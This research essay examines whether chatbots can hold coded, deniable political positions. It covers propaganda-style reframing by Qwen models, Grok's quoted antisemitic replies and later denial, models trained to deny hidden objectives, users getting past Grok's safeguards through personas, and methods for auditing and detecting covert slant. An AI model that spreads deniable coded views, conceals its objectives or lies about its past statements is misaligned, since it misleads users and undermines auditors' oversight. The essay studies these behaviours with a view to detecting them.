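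The wording of a request affects both how models evade it and whether the evasion works. Liu and colleagues found that the models refused less and deflected more in Chinese. An automated search also rephrased refused requests up to 64 times each while keeping their purpose. The models that refused most often were not the hardest to get around. Evasion protects a position poorly if rephrasing the request can get past it, though it may still deter a user who asks only once.

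Refusals can be misread as well. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, had very high refusal rates on Russian-language questions about political figures. It also found that some answers counted as refusals only because the model said it didn't know the person.

### From refusing to relabelling

When a model refuses, the user at least knows that something is missing. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where models instead gave answers that advance the Chinese government's account. They asked nine models that can read images, seven of them Chinese, about politically sensitive pictures and the people or events in them. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged all 21,708 answers.

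Four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models changed in a striking way.

| Model | Refused | Advanced the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Across all nine models, three quarters of the answers that advanced the official account replaced a sensitive subject with a harmless one or used a euphemism. Models described tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a "military parade" and a detention facility in Xinjiang as a "vocational skills education and training center". About half of these answers openly endorsed the government, and roughly one in seven deflected, for example by bringing up the faults of other countries.

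These examples differ in how deniable they are. "Vocational skills education and training center" is the government's own term, so a speaker could claim to be using the official name without endorsing it. That is the kind of reasonable alternative reading Camp requires. "Military parade" has no second reading that would make it true, so a speaker could only plead ignorance, which is often believable for a language model. Among inaccurate answers that advanced the official account, 57% of the failures involved invented or relabelled facts. The figure was 13% for other inaccurate answers, which mostly left things out.

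The language and form of the prompt made a large difference to how often models advanced the official account. They did so in 16.0% of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of answers to English ones, and the rate was higher in Chinese for every model, including the two from outside China. When the prompt named a person or event in words, the rate was 36.5%, and models refused another 25.0% of the time. When the same subjects appeared only as images, the rate was 9.8%.

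That last result suggests another explanation for the trend in Qwen. A model can't give the official account of a picture it doesn't recognise, and newer models probably recognise more. The newer models' answers were also about four times as long, so each had more room for an official phrase. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the four models differ in size and design, so the table can't show that Alibaba deliberately replaced refusals with propaganda.

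The judgments are also uncertain. Three human experts agreed well about refusals but much less about whether an answer advanced the official account (0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The AI judge missed more than half of the answers that most of the experts thought advanced it, so the true rates may be higher. When GPT-5.5 was used as a second judge, the difference between Chinese and other models was much smaller.

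Yang and colleagues call this reframing invisible because a user who doesn't know the history has no sign that anything is wrong. People who do know the history will recognise it at once, but they are mostly the government's critics, whereas a dog whistle is meant to please the people who understand it. The newest Qwen models also endorsed the government more openly than the older ones did. Among answers that advanced the official account, the share with overt endorsement rose from 47% to 75%. Official phrasing therefore counts as slant, and sometimes as plain advocacy. Refusal and deflection are weaker evidence of a position, because they can result from a rule about risky subjects with no opinion behind it.

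### Declining to give a view

A model can also tell the user that it is withholding an opinion. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, Claude should offer balanced information on contested political questions and generally not volunteer its own opinions. If a user asks directly, Claude may politely decline to share its view while acknowledging that it has one. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, calls for an objective point of view by default and fair descriptions of the significant positions.

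Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec take similar positions on misleading by implication. The constitution counts it as deception to create a false impression through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implicature. The Model Spec forbids a model to steer users toward an agenda of its own, including by selective emphasis or omission. It also treats withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as misleading. Anthropic's wording applies more directly to insinuation, and OpenAI's to slanted answers.

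Under either set of rules, a model may openly decline to take sides, because the user knows what it is withholding and can look elsewhere. A dog whistle relies on outsiders falsely believing that the phrase has only its ordinary meaning, and if someone asks about it, the speaker has to mislead them again to protect that belief. A speaker who chose "cosmopolitan elite" for its coded meaning and then insists they meant only the ordinary one is lying about what they meant, even though every word of the phrase may be defensible.

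Bush's "wonder-working power" is a borderline case, since it pleased people who knew the hymn but arguably misled nobody about anything important. Openly declining to give a view can also mislead. "As an AI, I have no political opinions" is a stronger claim than "I'd rather not say", and it is hard to reconcile with the left-leaning test results of all eight models in Löhr and colleagues' study. A model can also decline to give its opinion and then describe the two sides unequally, and the user may trust that description more because the model seemed scrupulous.

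Reticence alone isn't evidence that language models can hold coded positions, because it isn't meant to convey a position to anyone. The rules describe how developers want a model to behave, and a model may not follow them. An operator who fine-tunes an open model isn't bound by either document.

### How even-handed are the answers?

Both companies have published measurements of political bias. In October 2025 OpenAI reported testing its models with about 500 questions on 100 topics and scoring the answers for five faults, including political opinions presented as the model's own, one-sided coverage and unjustified refusals. It found about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias.

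Anthropic published a different test a month later. It used 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, such as essays for and against a policy, to check whether a model helped both sides equally well. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored slightly higher, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. These models have all since been replaced.

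People who use the models may see more bias than the companies' own graders do. Earlier in 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had thousands of Americans judge 24 models' answers to political questions. The participants saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and many Democrats agreed. Perceptions aren't a neutral standard either, since an accurate answer can look slanted to someone who dislikes the facts. But a model can score well on even-handedness by treating two claims alike when the evidence supports only one.

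The companies' tests are also better suited to detecting visible bias than the kind Arcuschin and colleagues measured. A grader who reads one answer can spot an opinion or a missing counterargument, but almost every answer would look fair if a preference changed only three decisions in a hundred, each with a sensible explanation. The 0.01% figure is therefore compatible with a small but consistent slant across millions of conversations.

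## What happens when the model is asked what it meant

A hint stays deniable only if the speaker can handle being asked what they meant by it. On 8 July 2025, many users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs there, what it meant by a remark about a Jewish-sounding surname. This is probably the best-documented case of a chatbot using a coded phrase in public and then having to explain it.

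### What Grok wrote on 8 July 2025

According to Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update*, a user asked Grok, "Who is this lady?" about a screenshot someone else had posted of a woman in a TikTok video. Grok answered that she was Cindy Steinberg, a "radical leftist" celebrating the deaths of white children in recent Texas floods. It added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say."

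The identification was false. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* found what appears to be the same video on TikTok from 2021, four years before the floods, and PolitiFact describes the Steinberg account on X as a troll account.

"Every damn time" is an everyday complaint, but in reply to a Jewish surname it is also an antisemitic meme, as Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) explains. Users asked Grok what it meant by the phrase, and some pressed it further. The table groups Grok's replies as quoted by CBS News, Mediaite, Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* and Fox Business' *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, goes on antisemitic tirade*.

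| What prompted the reply | What Grok replied | Kind of reply |
|---|---|---|
| Users asked about the surname remark | It was a "cheeky nod to the pattern-noticing meme" about Jewish surnames among left-wing activists | Disclosure |
| A user asked what it was implying | Such activists "often share Ashkenazi Jewish surnames", and noticing this "isn't bigotry" | Disclosure, with a figleaf |
| A user asked which 20th-century figure could best "deal with this problem" | Hitler, who would "spot the pattern" | Disclosure that goes beyond the original hint |
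| The Hitler answer drew attention | "Yeah, I said it." | Disclosure |
| A user showed it a screenshot of the Hitler answer | It was "a sarcastic jab at a troll" | Closest to literal retreat |
| The Hitler answer had disappeared from X | It was an error by "an earlier model iteration", and Grok condemned Nazism "unequivocally" | Disavowal |
| The next day | "I didn’t make any antisemitic comments yesterday or ever." | None of the four |

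Grok gave its most explicit explanations in response to the most direct follow-up questions. In one reply, it listed Shapiro, Goldstein and Cohen as further surnames of the "type" it meant. In another, quoted by Axios, it explained that a second phrase, "You know the type", also meant Jewish surnames. It softened the first explanation with "Not every time, but enough to raise eyebrows", but did not retract it.

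The question about a historical figure was a leading request for a new opinion, not a request for clarification. NPR found it in the comments under a post by Andrew Torba, founder of the social network Gab. Grok's answer openly praised Hitler and again ended with "every damn time." When a user asked why Hitler would be effective, Grok described rounding people up and putting them in camps.

The "sarcastic jab" reply resembles literal retreat because it presents an earlier statement as harmless. But it only dismisses the words as unserious, without giving them an innocent meaning. It is also about the praise of Hitler, not the phrase "every damn time." Grok did not describe that phrase as just an everyday complaint in any of the replies that these outlets quote.

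Grok's denial the next day doesn't fit the four categories, which assume that both sides agree on what the speaker said. Plausible deniability concerns what a statement meant, but Grok denied having made the statement, which anyone with a screenshot could disprove. The chatbot may have had no access to its earlier posts.

None of the quoted replies was a refusal. Grok stopped giving text answers in public on Tuesday afternoon and produced only images for a while, but Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that this was because xAI had disabled it.

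Grok wrote the replies in the table in several threads, so they don't show a single progression from confessing to boasting to repenting. CBS News reports that Grok admitted several times that it had misidentified the woman and then went back to making antisemitic comments about "Steinberg", sometimes in the same conversation.

### xAI's explanation

xAI apologised at the end of that week. In the statement that Engadget quotes, the company blamed an update late on 7 July that had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. By experimenting with the instructions, its engineers traced the behaviour to three lines. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending politically correct people. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

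According to xAI, the line about tone made Grok prioritize consistency with earlier posts in a thread, including "unsavory" ones, over answering responsibly. As a result, it reinforced whatever leanings users had already brought out, including hate speech.

This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Axios reports that Grok wrote on 5 July, two days before the update, that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council pointed out that Grok had used "every damn time" hundreds of times and that the behaviour wasn't new. NPR attributes the behaviour to a different instruction, which xAI added that weekend and removed on Tuesday. Under that instruction, Grok was not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. The thread's tone also explains the first remark less well than the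 later ones. The screenshot contained a crude comment about women in the military, but the user had asked only who the woman was.

The incident can't show whether language models in general can keep a position deniable, because the published instructions did not require Grok to do so. Grok was instructed to "tell it like it is", and it was following that instruction when it explained its coded language. NPR also reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok, so many of its later replies were to people who wanted an explicit answer. Reporters then quoted the most shocking replies. If Grok told some users that "every damn time" was only a figure of speech, those replies would not have made the news, so the table can't show how often Grok disclosed what it meant.

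The original remark, "And that surname?", was also hard to defend because it refers directly to the name and has no other reasonable reading. By Camp's standard, the speaker is therefore accountable for the message. A speaker who writes "cosmopolitan elite" in a paragraph about trade can much more plausibly claim an innocent meaning.

The incident shows that a popular chatbot used a known antisemitic code in answer to a neutral question and could explain what the code meant. This makes it harder to argue that the model repeated the phrase without any grasp of its meaning.

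### Why a model might explain itself by default

For an assistant, "What did you mean?" is like any other request for an explanation, which developers train it to answer clearly and fully. A person with something to hide treats the question as a threat, but a model would need some reason from its training or instructions to treat it differently from other such requests.

The thread itself also influences the reply, because a language model continues the text in front of it. A reply to a string of openly antisemitic posts is likely to sound like them even without an instruction about tone. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected 182,707 public threads involving Grok from March to October 2025 and found Grok generally robust against direct abuse, but users got past its safeguards by having it adopt a persona or mirror their tone. Olejnik's simulated partisans likewise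 became more extreme when they were responding to an argument. The same tendency could also keep a model guarded when its questioner is polite and academic.

Another reason is that the model may have no record of what it meant. Many current models reason privately before they answer, but standard chat services discard that reasoning after each turn (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*). When the follow-up arrives, the model has only the conversation, its instructions and whatever outlook training gave it, so it has to work out what its words meant much as another reader would.

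The most likely interpretation of "that surname? Every damn time" is antisemitic, so an honest attempt to explain the phrase discloses that meaning. With "cosmopolitan elite", the model could fall back on the literal meaning without any strategy, because the dictionary interpretation may be the most likely one. If this is right, models disclose the coded meaning by default mainly when the code was poorly hidden to begin with.

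### Can a model describe what training taught it?

A model whose position comes from a system prompt can read the position there. A fine-tuned model has no such text, so it can disclose the position only if it can put into words what it learned from examples.

Betley and colleagues tested this in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on examples that showed a behaviour without describing it, then asked the models about themselves. A model trained to choose risky gambles, for instance, described its attitude to risk as "risk-seeking". In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of these experiments on open models. The ranges in the table cover two versions of the training, one that adjusted a single layer of the network and one that adjusted every layer.

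| What the examples taught | Model | Answers that showed awareness of it |
|---|---|---|
| To prefer a risky gamble to a safe reward | Gemma 2 9B | 100% |
| To write insecure code | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 82–85% |
| To get someone to say "ring" | Gemma 2 27B | 66–72% |
| To get someone to say "spring" | Gemma 2 27B | 56–68% |

The last two rows come from a game called Make Me Say, which is the closest of the three to coded speech. The model talks to a person who doesn't know they are playing. It wins if the person says a secret word, the model never says it, and the person fails to guess what the model was after. The training therefore rewarded the model for steering the conversation without revealing its aim. Yet when the researchers asked it directly about the word it wanted the person to say, more than half of its answers gave the aim away.

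The answers to some of the questions are weak evidence of self-knowledge. When asked whether it prefers risk or safety, a model trained to pick the risky option might answer "risk" as one more risky choice. Bozoukov and colleagues did rule out the possibility that fine-tuning makes a model admit to anything. They extracted a steering direction from the insecure-code training, added it to a model, and asked the model about risk. It gave risk-aware answers only 10% to 11% of the time. In the reverse test, with risk directions and questions about code, the corresponding rate was 18% to 22%.

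*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues that answers the objection more strongly. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using a randomly generated weight for each attribute of the options. The models then reported these weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices, which a bias toward the word "risk" can't explain.

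Models can also describe a broader change in their own character. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained GPT-4.1 into misaligned behaviour and then back out of it. The misaligned versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and realigned versions rated themselves. Weckauff's other study, however, found models that gave harmful answers and still identified with the aligned AI.

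The results are much poorer for behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into the model. *Strangers to Themselves* asked 12 models to predict how they would act in nine evaluations of behaviour such as sycophancy, bias and lying under pressure. Their predictions were almost unrelated to what they did (a correlation of 0.04). Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well (0.28). The only consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that they estimated their own rate of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general.

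Betley and colleagues gave a model one distinct habit and then asked about it, whereas *Strangers to Themselves* asked about loose tendencies that had built up over all of training. A political view that an operator has recently fine-tuned into a model looks more like the first case, so the model may well be able to state it. A slight political leaning from pretraining looks more like the second, so a model's denial of it would be weak evidence. The flattery could also make a model more likely to deny a position that most people condemn. None of these experiments gave a model a political ideology and then asked the model to state it.

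### Denying a goal and defending a sentence

A model that can describe its position may still not do so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found that models with implanted behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, sometimes admitted them readily, but far less often after being trained not to. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) found that GPT-4.1 denied having an objective that its instructions told it to keep secret, and that training it to admit factual mistakes made it admit the objective almost every time.

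So a model won't necessarily disclose what it is hiding. But these experiments test denying a goal, which is much simpler than defending an ambiguous sentence. A model can falsely answer "no" every time it is asked "Do you have a hidden objective?", and it doesn't have to explain anything it has already written.

A speaker defending a sentence has to find an innocent reading that fits the words already on record and the conversation around them, and then has to stay consistent with that reading. When Hawley said that he used "cosmopolitan" in Martha Nussbaum's sense, he committed himself to that sense everywhere else he used the word in his speech. When Paul Ryan said that his remarks about inner cities also covered rural poverty, he invited the question of why he had singled out the inner cities. Each explanation gives the questioner something new to check, while a flat denial does not,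 which may be why it is easier to train a model to give a flat denial.

The more often a model is asked what it meant, the more likely it is to slip. If it keeps to its innocent reading in 95% of replies, and each reply is independent, the chance that it gets through ten follow-ups without a slip is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% per reply, the chance is about 90%. But a hundred people may ask a public chatbot the same question, and the chance that it never slips is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A politician can give one prepared answer and then stop taking questions, whereas Grok was answering many people at once, and they could compare its replies.

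Real lapses probably aren't independent. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026), a small study of why chatbots fail as hosts of a number-guessing game, also treats lapses as independent to simplify its simulations, but warns that real models may fail more often late in a long game. If so, a model would do better than the calculation suggests in a short exchange and worse in a long one.

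Guessing games show a more basic limit on what a model can keep hidden. Baldelli and colleagues proved that a chatbot that sees only the public conversation can't reliably host Hangman. Suppose the letters so far fit both "cat" and "car", and the player guesses "t". The right reply depends on which word the host chose, but the conversation is the same either way. A model with no other record must choose its reply in the same way in both cases, so it can't always be right.

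Baldelli and colleagues stopped the game partway and continued it in separate copies. In one copy they asked the model for its secret word, and in the others about different words that also fitted. Ordinary chat models, whatever their size, failed to confirm one word and reject the rest.

The proof applies to secrets that a model makes up during a conversation. It doesn't apply to a political outlook, because the weights and the system prompt are the same at every turn. It also doesn't prevent a model from retreating to the literal meaning of its words. Once the model has stated its innocent reading, it can refer back to that reading in the conversation before every later answer. The risk of inconsistency is greatest at the first follow-up, when the model hasn't yet explained itself and two copies of it may give different explanations.

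### Would the persona last that long?

A consistent defence also needs a speaker who stays the same, and characters assigned in a prompt tend to fade. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. Some conversations were interviews about the character, and others were ordinary requests for things like recipes and travel plans.

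In both kinds of conversation, the models gradually lost the character's knowledge and style and broke character more often. The loss was greater in the conversations about ordinary tasks. All the conversations were well under each model's maximum length, so the models had not run out of room for the prompt.

As the characters faded, the models went back to their usual behaviour rather than becoming erratic. By the last round, a program that looked for word patterns distinguishing the characters from the ordinary assistant found 41% fewer than at the start. The models also refused more unsafe requests as the conversation went on, which brought them closer to their normal behaviour. Larger models kept their characters better, but even the largest lost some of the character.

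If a coded political persona fades in this way, the assistant's usual manner will return after enough rounds, and the assistant will probably condemn the idea that the persona had been hinting at. How soon this happens is uncertain. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds and suggested that the system prompt has less influence as the conversation gets longer. Follow-up questions about what the speaker meant may slow the drift, because they keep the conversation on the persona, as the interviews did.

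Questions about the model itself can have the opposite effect on a model that starts as the ordinary assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared three models' activations in their normal role with those in 275 other roles, and found a direction that measures how assistant-like a reply is. They also ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Requests for help with code or editing kept the models close to the assistant role. Emotional disclosures moved them away from it, and so did messages that pressed them to reflect on their own workings, such as a complaint that the model was "still hedging".

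Lu and colleagues found that the content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how assistant-like the next reply was, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. They conclude that how assistant-like a model is depends more on what the user has just said than on how assistant-like it was before. This is a problem for a speaker who has to give the same account to a friend, a stranger and an opponent. It also fits the behavior of Grok, which was crude with users who wanted crudeness and contrite with users who complained. But the user messages in Lu and colleagues' conversations depended partly on what the model had said earlier, so the two influences are hard to separate completely.

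A persona that recovers from a lapse has still failed at deniability, because someone trying to establish what a politically loaded phrase meant would quote the lapse. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studies agents that lose the system-level instruction for their persona while the conversation still describes it. In one example, the agent seems to return to its character as normal after a direct contradiction in the chat ("I'm reading you on Discord, mate"). A user who only wants company might overlook this.

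A fine-tuned persona might last longer than a prompted one. A prompted character fades toward the model's default, but an ideology that training has spread across many subjects is part of that default, so the model may have nothing milder to return to. The studies of long conversations used prompted characters or the ordinary assistant, so they don't show whether a fine-tuned political persona would last. Even if it did, it would disclose its position in every conversation if it answered questions frankly.

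Most public exchanges are too short for the slow fading of an instruction to matter. Threads in Migliarini and colleagues' collection most often had three turns, and the conversations in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' experiment were longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chats. A coded persona on a social network would usually have to last through only one or two follow-ups. Only a determined questioner, such as a journalist or an auditor, would continue long enough for the original instruction's effect to weaken.

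## How to test and detect coded positions

Reporters covering Grok could quote its own explanations of its coded language. But if a model kept giving an innocent explanation, an auditor would have only its answers as evidence. The auditor could compare them with other answers or judge each one separately.

### Comparing answers before and after a change

Suppose a company quietly adds a political instruction to its chatbot's system prompt. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested a way to notice this from outside. They adapted a statistical method that other researchers had designed to detect the unauthorised use of a company's system prompt. It works as follows:

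1. Write a few open questions on the topic. For politics, Kröger and Barkett used five, such as what role government should play in addressing economic inequality.
2. Ask the model each question several times and keep the answers as a baseline. One answer isn't enough, because a chatbot words its answers differently each time.
3. Later, ask the same questions the same number of times.
4. Convert every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the embeddings in each batch.
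5. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction and lower if they don't.
6. Run a permutation test. For each question, shuffle the old and new answers together, split them at random into two batches and recalculate the similarity. Do this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits are at least as dissimilar as the real batches, conclude that the model has changed.

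In the political test, a hidden instruction gave the model sympathy for or an interest in one of 20 controversies, such as "Spygate", Donald Trump's claim that Barack Obama planted a spy in Trump's 2016 campaign. The model had to let this influence its answers without mentioning it, and none of the five questions was about the controversy. Kröger and Barkett compared 100 pairs of batches for each of three models; the prompt had changed in 62 pairs and stayed the same in 38. The method correctly identified whether the prompt had changed in 98% of pairs for Claude Sonnet 4, 99% for GPT-4o and 100% for GPT-4o mini.

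This shows that an outsider can detect the effect of a belief that a model never mentions. But the method detects any change, political or not. Kröger and Barkett point out that even typing errors in a system prompt can trigger it. They did not test an apolitical instruction, such as an interest in gardening. Some of the 20 controversies were real scandals, such as Bridgegate, the closure of traffic lanes in New Jersey as political retribution. An interest in Bridgegate doesn't amount to an ideology, yet the method missed only one changed prompt across all three models.

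The test may also catch answers that aren't coded. In one published example, the hidden instruction described a respected member of a conservative Christian community who never mentions their faith. Asked about abortion, the model did not mention religion, but any reader could see which side its answer favoured, because it wrote that policy should support "both mothers and unborn children" and that the goal should be to make abortion rarer.

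The method also needs a baseline from before the change, and that baseline may not be neutral. Kröger and Barkett compared xAI's published prompt for Grok 4 with a version they had rewritten from a conservative Christian viewpoint. The method was right about all 50 pairs, but the published prompt, which they treated as neutral, already contained an instruction like the one NPR blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts.

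An auditor who tests an unchanged model every week at a 5% significance threshold should expect two or three false alarms a year on each topic (52 × 0.05 = 2.6). Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that repeated testing would need a statistical correction.

### Comparing answers to matched questions

An auditor with no baseline can compare a model's answers about opposing subjects. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) paired subjects with similar roles on the left and right, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They gave models the same request about both subjects in each pair, then used GPT-5.5 to judge how differently the two answers treated them. They had it check for 38 techniques, including one-sided caveats and moralising.

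When asked to criticise two religions, for example, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm done by Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered narrower criticisms. On a scale where 100% means no detectable difference in treatment, GPT-5.5 scored 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 41% and Grok 4.1 Fast 47%. Phan and colleagues argue that each technique is defensible by itself and that the bias is "only detectable in aggregate", as it was in the loan decisions that cited a real debt ratio.

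The paired prompts are never perfectly matched. Obama and Reagan did different things in office, so fair answers about them should differ somewhat. A low score is also evidence of slant rather than of a coded position, because the judge compares two answers and never checks whether two groups of readers understand the same answer differently.

Who is asking can distort these comparisons too. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put 500 partisan survey questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the models had no information about the asker, their answers were closer to those of Democrats than Republicans on 70–77% of the questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, this fell to 14–43%.

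The researchers also asked the models which answer an unidentified asker wanted to hear. For the 30 most partisan questions, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. An audit may therefore partly measure the model's predictions about the auditor.

A coded speaker gives Republicans and Democrats the same words, unlike a speaker who tells each group something different. A test that lets each group question the model separately might not distinguish these behaviors, so both groups need to read the same answers.

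### Judging answers one at a time

In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr tested whether a detector could recognise a hidden purpose from a single answer. They defined ten kinds of hidden intention, including strategic vagueness, political manipulation and covert advertising, and instructed two small models to show each kind only on certain topics. For strategic vagueness, for example, a model became evasive about AI or about exercise and answered other questions normally. They used 400 prompts for each kind, or 4,000 in total.

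The researchers first trained classifiers on embeddings of the answers. The classifiers worked well on familiar topics, but for several kinds of intention their F1 score fell below 15 out of 100 when the same behaviour appeared on a new topic. They also flagged innocent answers that resembled the manipulative ones. They had apparently learned to recognise the topic more than the behaviour.

Language models were better judges when the prompt described the kind of intention to look for. An auditor often won't know what kind to look for, so the researchers also tried asking only whether an answer was manipulative. The table shows how four of the judges did on two of the ten sets.

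| Judge | Vague answers missed, with a description | Without one | Innocent answers in the political set flagged, with a description | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 96% | 1% | 25% |
| o3 | 51% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 20% | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 12% | 12% | 1% | 94% |

Without a description, three of the judges missed nearly all the strategic vagueness. Claude Opus 4 caught most of it but flagged manipulation in almost all of the political set. Across all ten kinds, the newer GPT-5.4 produced fewer false positives than GPT-4.1 (10% vs. 19%) but missed more real cases (27% vs. 20%).

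Coded speech would probably be harder to detect than these results suggest. In the test, "political manipulation" meant openly promoting extremist views on immigration or equality, so a judge that caught it might still miss a dog whistle. The researchers read the written reasoning of one judge, QwQ-32B, and found that it often explained manipulative answers away as harmless. Deniable wording makes this mistake easier because it always has an innocent reading.

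Human annotators also had trouble telling which answers were strategically vague. The three annotators agreed only moderately (0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but their majority verdict was correct for all 40 answers they checked. A panel may therefore be reliable even when its members often disagree.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if coded answers are rare. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers are coded, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the others. For 10,000 answers, the results would be:

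| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not coded | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are correct, or about 15%. The general formula for this precision is

precision = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)),

where π is the proportion of answers that are coded, TPR is the proportion of coded answers that the detector catches, and FPR is the proportion of other answers that it wrongly flags.

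Catching every coded answer would raise precision, the share of flags that are correct, to only 17%. Reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise it to 90%. Without a description, GPT-4.1 had much higher error rates on average than the example assumes. At GPT-4.1's average rates, only about 4% of its flags would be correct if 1% of answers were manipulative.

The 1% is an assumption, since nobody knows how often chatbots give coded answers. *Unknown Unknowns* reports at least one example of each hidden intention from every public model tested for it, but the researchers wrote the prompts to provoke such answers and did not estimate how common they are.

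Even when individual flags are unreliable, the share of answers flagged can provide evidence about a model. In the example, the detector flags 5.85% of the chatbot's answers, compared with 5% for a model that never gives coded answers. With 1,000 answers from each model, chance could easily produce that difference. With 10,000 from each, the difference would be about 2.7 times its standard error, which is fairly strong evidence that the models differ. An auditor could then suspect the chatbot without knowing which of its answers were coded. This works only if the detector makes mistakes at the same rate on both models. A model that discusses immigration more often may produce more false alarms for that reason alone.

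### A proposed experiment

None of these methods establishes whether two audiences understand the same answer differently, or what the model does when someone asks about it. The experiment described here would test both, but it is only a proposal:

1. Plant a political position in a model, by fine-tuning or with a system prompt, and require the model to express it only indirectly. The researchers then know what the model would reveal if it disclosed its position.
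2. Prepare two controls: the original model with no planted position, and a copy that states the position openly.
3. Ask all the models the same questions. Give the answers, unlabelled and in random order, to readers who know the relevant code and readers who don't.
4. Ask each reader what the writer believes, without mentioning codes or dog whistles.
5. Ask each model neutral follow-up questions, such as "What did you mean by that?", up to five times.
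6. Have people who don't know which model wrote each reply sort the replies into literal retreat, disclosure, disavowal and refusal.

The original model shows how often readers find a position that nobody planted. The openly partisan copy shows whether readers can recognise the position at all, and whether the follow-up questions get a frank answer from a model that is open about its position. It would also be useful to include a model that is deliberately vague but has no position, because readers might mistake its evasions for hints.

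The follow-ups have to be neutral because a question like "Did you mean Jews?" supplies the hidden meaning, and the model may agree out of sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel's results also suggest repeating the conversations with askers who claim different politics. A model that gives only the literal meaning to a liberal but discloses the hidden one to a conservative hasn't kept its position deniable, since the conservative can publish the conversation.

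### Finding out what readers understood

In *Distributional properties of political dogwhistle representations in Swedish BERT*, Hertzberg, Sayeed and colleagues (2022) had people replace a phrase instead of asking them whether it was a dog whistle, which would have prompted them to look for one. In their example, "The Swedish unions are controlled by globalists," replacing "globalists" with an antisemitic slur rather than "people concerned with international affairs" shows that the reader understood the coded meaning.

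Researchers asked a sample of 1,000 Swedes to replace five suspected dog whistles with other words. Between 13% and 35% of the replacements, depending on the phrase, gave the coded meaning. The researchers who sorted the replacements agreed completely on which ones did so for "suburban gang", but much less for "remigration", which can mean that immigrants leave voluntarily or that the state deports them.

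Their instructions gave a small hint by asking what the phrase "really" meant. The survey described in *Who leads?* (Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues, 2025) is a better model for the proposed experiment, because people there were only told to keep the meaning of the sentence intact. In it, 900 Swedes replaced words in sentences containing 12 possible dog whistles, and the researchers sorted each answer as coded, literal or neither.

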